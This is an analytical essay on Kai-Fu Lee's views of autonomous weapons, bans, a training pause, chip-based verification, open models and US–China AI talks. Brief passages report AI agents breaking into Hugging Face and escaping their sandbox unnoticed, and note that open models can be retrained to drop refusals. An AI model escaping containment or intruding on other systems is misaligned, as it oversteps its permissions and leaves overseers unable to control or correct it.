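Lee credits nuclear deterrence with keeping nuclear weapons in check and even with reducing conventional war. A country that strikes first can expect a nuclear strike in return, so it would be destroying itself. For this to work, the victim has to know who attacked, and the attacker has to have something to lose. Suppose an attack brings a gain of G and retaliation would cost the attacker L. If p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and strikes back, the attack is a bad bet when

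p × L > G

A country that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction, so even a small chance of retaliation deters it. Retaliation for a drone attack would usually be much milder. If the attacker stood to lose five times what it gained, the chance of retaliation would have to be above 20 percent to deter it. Lee argues that a surprise attack by autonomous weapons may be untraceable, which pushes that chance toward zero. The attacker may also be a terrorist group with no territory to hit, and so have little to lose. A victim who guesses wrong may retaliate against a country that did nothing, which is one way Lee thinks such an attack could escalate to nuclear war.

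Much of this argument applies to any cheap drone, autonomous or not. Deterrence wouldn't restrain a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb either. The main protection against that so far has been the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and nothing in a small drone is that hard to get. Autonomy does make an attack harder to trace, because a piloted drone usually needs a radio link, which defenders can jam or follow back to the pilot.

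Lee's claim is weaker for large attacks. An attacker has to buy and arm thousands of drones, then bring them close to the target because small drones don't fly far. Attacks by states also leave wreckage. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, partly because of the debris. Iran denied it, and neither country bombed Iran in response. So investigators may well find a culprit, but a denial can still make retaliation politically difficult.

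### Three remedies

Lee considers three remedies and finds problems with each. The first is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person makes every lethal decision. He objects that these weapons get much of their speed and precision from having no human in the loop, so a country that wants to win the arms race may refuse to add one. The rule would also be hard to enforce, and the protection would depend on the character of whoever made the decision.

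According to Scharre, countries have had missile defense systems since at least the 1980s that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human in the loop, because people react too slowly. Even when a human is in the loop, they may decide very little. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, cites press reports that the US military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty officers sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each.

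Scharre still thinks human control is essential, and tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a new warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. But he later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so the story also supports Lee's point about how much depends on the individual.

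The second remedy is a ban. Lee points out that thousands of AI experts have supported one, and says that earlier bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons "appear to have been effective". The record of those bans is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty against them, and Syria used chlorine after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. But most countries gave up chemical weapons, and in 2023 international inspectors confirmed that the last declared stocks were gone.

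Inspectors can do that because chemical weapons require particular chemicals and equipment. A software update can make an ordinary drone autonomous, so an inspector who checked it the day before would have found nothing. The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for a narrow rule. Countries agreed to it in 1995, before armies relied on such weapons, and it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how to check claims about AI systems, similarly concludes that arms control is more likely to succeed when there are clear lines.

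Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains why a total ban is unlikely. He argues that bans tend to hold when a weapon seems horrible, has little military value, and only a few countries need to cooperate. Autonomous weapons may seem horrible, but they are very useful and many countries can build them. A total ban would also cover missile defenses that navies won't give up. In the book and in later writing, he considers narrower limits more feasible, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Militaries would give up less under such a ban, because they need machine speed much less against soldiers on foot than against missiles. He has also proposed keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and agreeing on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

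No treaty would bind the terrorists in Lee's essay, and a ban on states can do less to stop them as the weapon becomes cheaper and easier to build. A ban could still help indirectly if it stopped arms companies from mass-producing small armed drones that terrorists could buy or steal, because a hobbyist may be able to build one such drone at home but not 10,000.

Lee's third remedy is regulation, and he asks how anyone would define an autonomous weapon or audit for violations. He told Bremmer that AI audits should start with the cases that almost everyone agrees on, and that approach works fairly well here too. It leads to something like Scharre's narrower ban, since a drone that uses facial recognition to hunt people is a much clearer case than a missile defense system.

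Lee wonders whether, in the very long term, countries could agree to fight wars only with robots or only in software. But a country losing such a war can always go back to killing people, and the agreement gives it no reason not to. Scharre thinks that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end."

The essay does not choose among the three remedies. In the 2021 interview with Bremmer published by GZERO Media, Lee said autonomous weapons should be "treated like chemical weapons or biological weapons", which sounds like support for a ban. He then said he hoped countries would "find a way to ban or regulate it", which leaves the choice open.

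### China's position

Lee says the main obstacle to a ban is opposition from the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. He does not mention China's position. China was not openly against a ban, so his list isn't wrong, but the ban China had in mind was very limited.

In 2016 China told a UN meeting that it supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons like the one on blinding lasers, according to Lawfare. In its April 2018 position paper, China dropped that support and defined the weapons very narrowly. A few days later its delegation called for a ban anyway, but only on using the weapons, not developing them.

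China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) shows how narrow the definition is. It proposes a ban on weapons that have all five of these traits:

- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervenes or controls them at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets
- they learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect

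Few armies would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*, because each one looks for a particular face rather than killing regardless of target. The paper says that acceptable weapons must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, but it lets each country decide how to ensure this. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the five-part test leaves out many weapons that China is itself developing.

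China has not firmly committed itself either way since then. In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". A week later, 156 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for progress toward an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute.

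### The talks in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers. It has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026) notes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favor of binding rules.

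The meeting ended before dawn on November 21 without a commitment to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text at about two in the morning still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold campaigns for a treaty and is not neutral, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

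All three countries on Lee's 2021 list still resisted binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also opposed. According to Bot Mutiny, China was among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, but it could do so without having to follow through because Russia was blocking one.

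Supporters could negotiate a treaty somewhere else, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

In 2021 Lee called autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger". The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-assisted" often means that software suggests a target and a person approves it, which falls outside Lee's definition. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few cases but not widely. That is less use than Lee's essay suggested, but it is moving in the direction he expected. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

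### Why Lee accepts a ban here

Lee's example of technology controlling technology is the circuit breaker. Stock exchanges use a similar mechanism to halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre says there is no good way to do this in war. Nobody can impose a halt on two armies the way an exchange can on its traders.

Technical remedies can also make this problem worse. Jamming piloted drones has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. A person still picks the target for many of these drones, but making them fully autonomous would be a fairly small step. Lee doesn't make this argument. He says only that small drones are too nimble to be easily stopped, which is reason enough to doubt a purely technical defense.

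Lee's position is also consistent with his business interests. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably cost his companies very little, unlike strict privacy law or a licensing regime for chatbots.

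## Advanced models, a pause and US–China cooperation

A halt to the training of advanced models would have affected Lee's business much more directly than a weapons treaty. In March 2023, the month he founded 01.AI, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major developer stopped.

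When the moderator at The Economic Club of New York raised the idea of a pause in February 2024, Lee said he would favor one "if it could be implemented and reliably detected", but called it too impractical.

In 2018 Lee had seen little need for a pause. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no engineering evidence" that superintelligent machines were coming. He said the string of breakthroughs reported in newspapers was really one algorithm, deep learning, applied to one task after another, much as people once found new uses for electricity. He was "not going to say never", but he was fairly confident that AI would not reach human-level intelligence within twenty years. The field had produced one real breakthrough in sixty-two years, so he thought another within ten was possible but hard to count on.

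In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every large language model since. Lee now lists it beside deep learning among the big advances of recent years. At a talk in New York, he admitted that generative AI had come faster than he expected. He had thought a system trained to predict the next word would need five or six more huge breakthroughs before it showed general intelligence, and he credited OpenAI with being right. He also called the existential threats from AI "legitimate problems", though he spent most of the talk on business.

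In a December 2025 talk at Stanford for the US-Asia Technology Management Center, Lee described a race in which American and Chinese companies would reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) within 6 to 12 months of one another. He expected AI to take over supervision in more and more fields, and said people remained in charge of hospitals, banks and insurers mainly because of regulation.

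### Could anyone verify a pause?

Lee objected to a pause mainly because AI has no equivalent of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that nuclear arms inspectors look for. He also thought that curious people would always find chips somewhere, and he dismissed building a shut-off code into the chips as "science fiction".

The nearest equivalent to fissile material is the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would need

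10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about a billion dollars. They would need a large data center and power supply, which are hard to hide. Very few factories can make such chips.

But the number of chips needed keeps falling. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would take about 11,000 chips after one year and 3,600 after two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. California's law on leading developers uses the same figure of 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, and a pause with that threshold would not have stopped those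 Claude models. This supports Lee, because inspectors who count computation could miss the models that matter most.

US chip policy gives some evidence against Lee's claim that the resources for building large models "cannot" be controlled. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. If Moonshot is right, governments can control these resources at least partly.

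Slowing a rival is easier than verifying a pause, though. An export rule only has to reduce the supply of chips, while a pause requires each side to be confident that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model on chips they already own, and American developers own a great many. The same chips can be used to train models and to run them for users, so an inspector would have to tell the two uses apart, perhaps from power use or the traffic between chips, without learning the developer's secrets.

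The shut-off code is the most realistic part of the scheme. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in, but it has refused on principle to add kill switches, which suggests that the obstacle to shut-off code is mostly commercial and political. Lee was right that nobody could have verified a pause in 2024, but he was too sure that this would never change. He also gave up nothing by conditionally supporting a pause, since a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given a new company like 01.AI time to catch up.

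### Open and closed models

Since Lee did not think anyone could stop the technology, he worried about who would control it. He said in New York that OpenAI should rename itself "Closed AI", and that it was "very dangerous" to let one or two companies control systems far smarter than people. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so professors, students and startups cannot retrain it or learn how to make it behave as people intend. Lee expected the next innovation to come from people like them rather than a large company.

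He also wanted open models to help poorer countries. In 2024 he warned of "a disaster in the making" in countries with many routine workers and no AI companies to tax. At Stanford he said that Chinese open models greatly help developing countries, which want the technology but cannot afford American prices and don't insist on the best. Free models are a real benefit to these countries, but running them still takes chips and electricity, and they don't replace lost wages.

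The New York moderator asked about the usual objection to open models, that they could help someone build a biological weapon. Lee had raised the same danger a minute earlier. He replied that closed models might be even more dangerous, because fewer people understand them and everyone depends on one or two companies to fight off attackers. He argued that open models let "the great majority of good people" work on defenses, and that the Linux operating system is no less secure for being open.

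Linux is a poor comparison. Programmers can read its code, find a flaw and publish a fix. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, and the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Someone with modest skills can also retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Having more defenders helps in computer security, where flaws can be patched, but nobody can protect people against a new germ so quickly. Lee's answer did not address that problem.

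The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. On that estimate, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January would be free to download by July or August, with no company watching how people use it. Until then, defenders could use the closed model to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, but only if its developer gives them access. A large software company might do that in weeks, while a hospital with old equipment might not manage it in a year.

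Recent incidents don't settle whether closed models are safer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had kept its model closed.

Lee has been more flexible about openness in practice than in argument. In New York in February 2024, he said that everything 01.AI had made so far was open, but that the company had investors to satisfy and might not stay open. He later said at Stanford that it built a closed model about 14 months after its founding, which was roughly three months after the New York talk. 01.AI subsequently stopped training large frontier models because Lee saw no prospect of raising a billion dollars. It now builds software for businesses and benefits when other companies give good models away.

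Lee conceded that openness has a drawback for the United States, which will hold its lead for longer if American companies keep their breakthroughs secret. He answered that people in AI have an obligation to the world first and to their countries second.

### The study group

At Stanford, Lee compared the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) to four geniuses competing for a Nobel Prize. Each wants to reach AGI first, so it raises enormous sums and keeps its models closed. He compared Chinese developers to a "study group" whose members compete but accept that they all learn from one another. They expect everyone to get there within a year or so, and they would rather spend a billion dollars and learn from whoever spends a trillion. After that they can compete on business models.

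Lee did not expect the United States and China to collaborate. He thought the world would benefit anyway, because Americans would make most of the breakthroughs and Chinese companies would spread them through open models.

The comparison holds only if a short lead doesn't matter much. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader's new AI then doubles the speed of its research. During the six months the follower needs to reach that point, the leader does twelve months' worth of work at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and does the same work in six months. The gap is still six months on the calendar, which is how Lee measures it, but the gap in ability has doubled. That may be harmless if the two are selling office software, but it would matter a great deal to a government comparing cyberweapons.

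The study group also needs more advanced developers to copy. Lee said followers might work out a new method themselves, or "just distill the models", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American developers forbid this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If American companies stop it, the division of labor Lee described will work less well.

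In November 2025 he made a similar case at the US-China Hong Kong Forum, as Chen and Chen report in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must be restricted*. In his view, Silicon Valley had taught the US government to expect that "one country will squash other countries", as companies do to their rivals. He said this assumption "may not be correct" and that competition would be more constructive if more people understood the Chinese approach.

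Seven years earlier, Lee had described the Chinese approach very differently, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese founders were "gladiators" who "don't want to just win, they want everyone else to lose". Both descriptions can be true if companies share research and then fight over customers, which is roughly what he said at Stanford. But companies may also be sharing because they are behind. 01.AI closed its best model once it thought it had the strongest one in China, and a Chinese developer that took the world lead would have the same reason to close its own.

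### Have export controls failed?

The United States has tried to preserve its lead with export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Lee has always played these down. In 2024 he called them a "short-term inconvenience". At Stanford he called them a "nuisance" for companies that want to spend a billion dollars on training, and said they mostly blocked trillion-dollar projects that Chinese companies did not want and could not afford. He added that Chinese chips are good enough for running models, though not cheap to use, and that running models is a much larger job than training them.

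According to a machine-written profile published with the transcript of the US-Asia Technology Management Center talk, Lee went further at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying that the controls have "failed" to contain China and blaming any chip shortage on thrift or limited supply. The profile gives no source for the remark, so its wording is less certain than that of his earlier statements.

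The chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building very good models, but they could still count as a success if they were meant to keep a rival behind. Lee said in 2024 that a company without the best chips would pay more, take longer, need more people and perhaps never build the best model.

He also told his Stanford audience that ByteDance could get around the controls by training in other countries. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers targets that kind of workaround. Chinese companies may be thrifty partly because they can't get the chips. If so, their lack of interest in giant training runs is weak evidence of what they would do without the controls.

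Bessent told CNBC that the best chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own supply. He thought the companies were "probably many years behind", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The weak orders fit Lee's view about as well as Bessent's. Inspectors could count the best chips fairly easily while nearly all of them came from a single supply chain. A separate Chinese supply chain would make counting much harder, and so make a future pause harder to verify.

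### The official talks

Lee has said much less about what the two governments should do together. He proposed no agreement between them in his New York conversation or his Stanford talk. At Stanford he advised American companies and investors to look more closely at what China is building. The calls for limits on military AI at the Hong Kong forum came from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, and Christopher Nixon Cox of the Richard Nixon Foundation proposed joint work to keep AI out of bioweapons.

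The Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026) reproduces a summary from Lee's WeChat account. The summary responds to fears of runaway AI with a "safety engineering mindset", which includes explainability (working out why a model acts as it does) and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model). It doesn't specify who would check that a sandbox is secure, and five months later OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

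Chinese specialists have made more concrete proposals. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects those made around President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested exchanging methods for testing models, rehearsing for accidents and setting up a way to report incidents, since one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Sun wanted to extend an existing US–Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to limit talks to high-risk problems and warned against using security as a pretext for restricting open-source models.

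The two governments reached that nuclear understanding in 2024, after their first formal talks on AI in May of that year, and then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. During Trump's visit they agreed to resume talks. Bessent expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. On September 20 he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, with chip export controls left off the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

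President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for that round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November discuss?"). It called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so. It also called for more countries to have a say. The American agenda overlapped with this one. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China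 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Companies could learn through an incident channel that a rival's agents had escaped, which they can't learn through Lee's study group. They can copy a rival's product without any contact between governments, but copying it wouldn't reveal an escape. The channel would still depend on the developer noticing the escape, which California alleges OpenAI failed to do in July.

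Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. The disputes over chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

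It is unclear whether the November round took place, as there was no clear report of a meeting by early December. Gilad Abiri's November 24 commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), carried a photo caption that still described the round as due that month. The commentary argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

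If the talks succeed, they could put Lee in a difficult position. In May Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs. An agreement that achieved this would have to restrict the most capable open models, including the Chinese models that Lee expects to bring AI to poorer countries.
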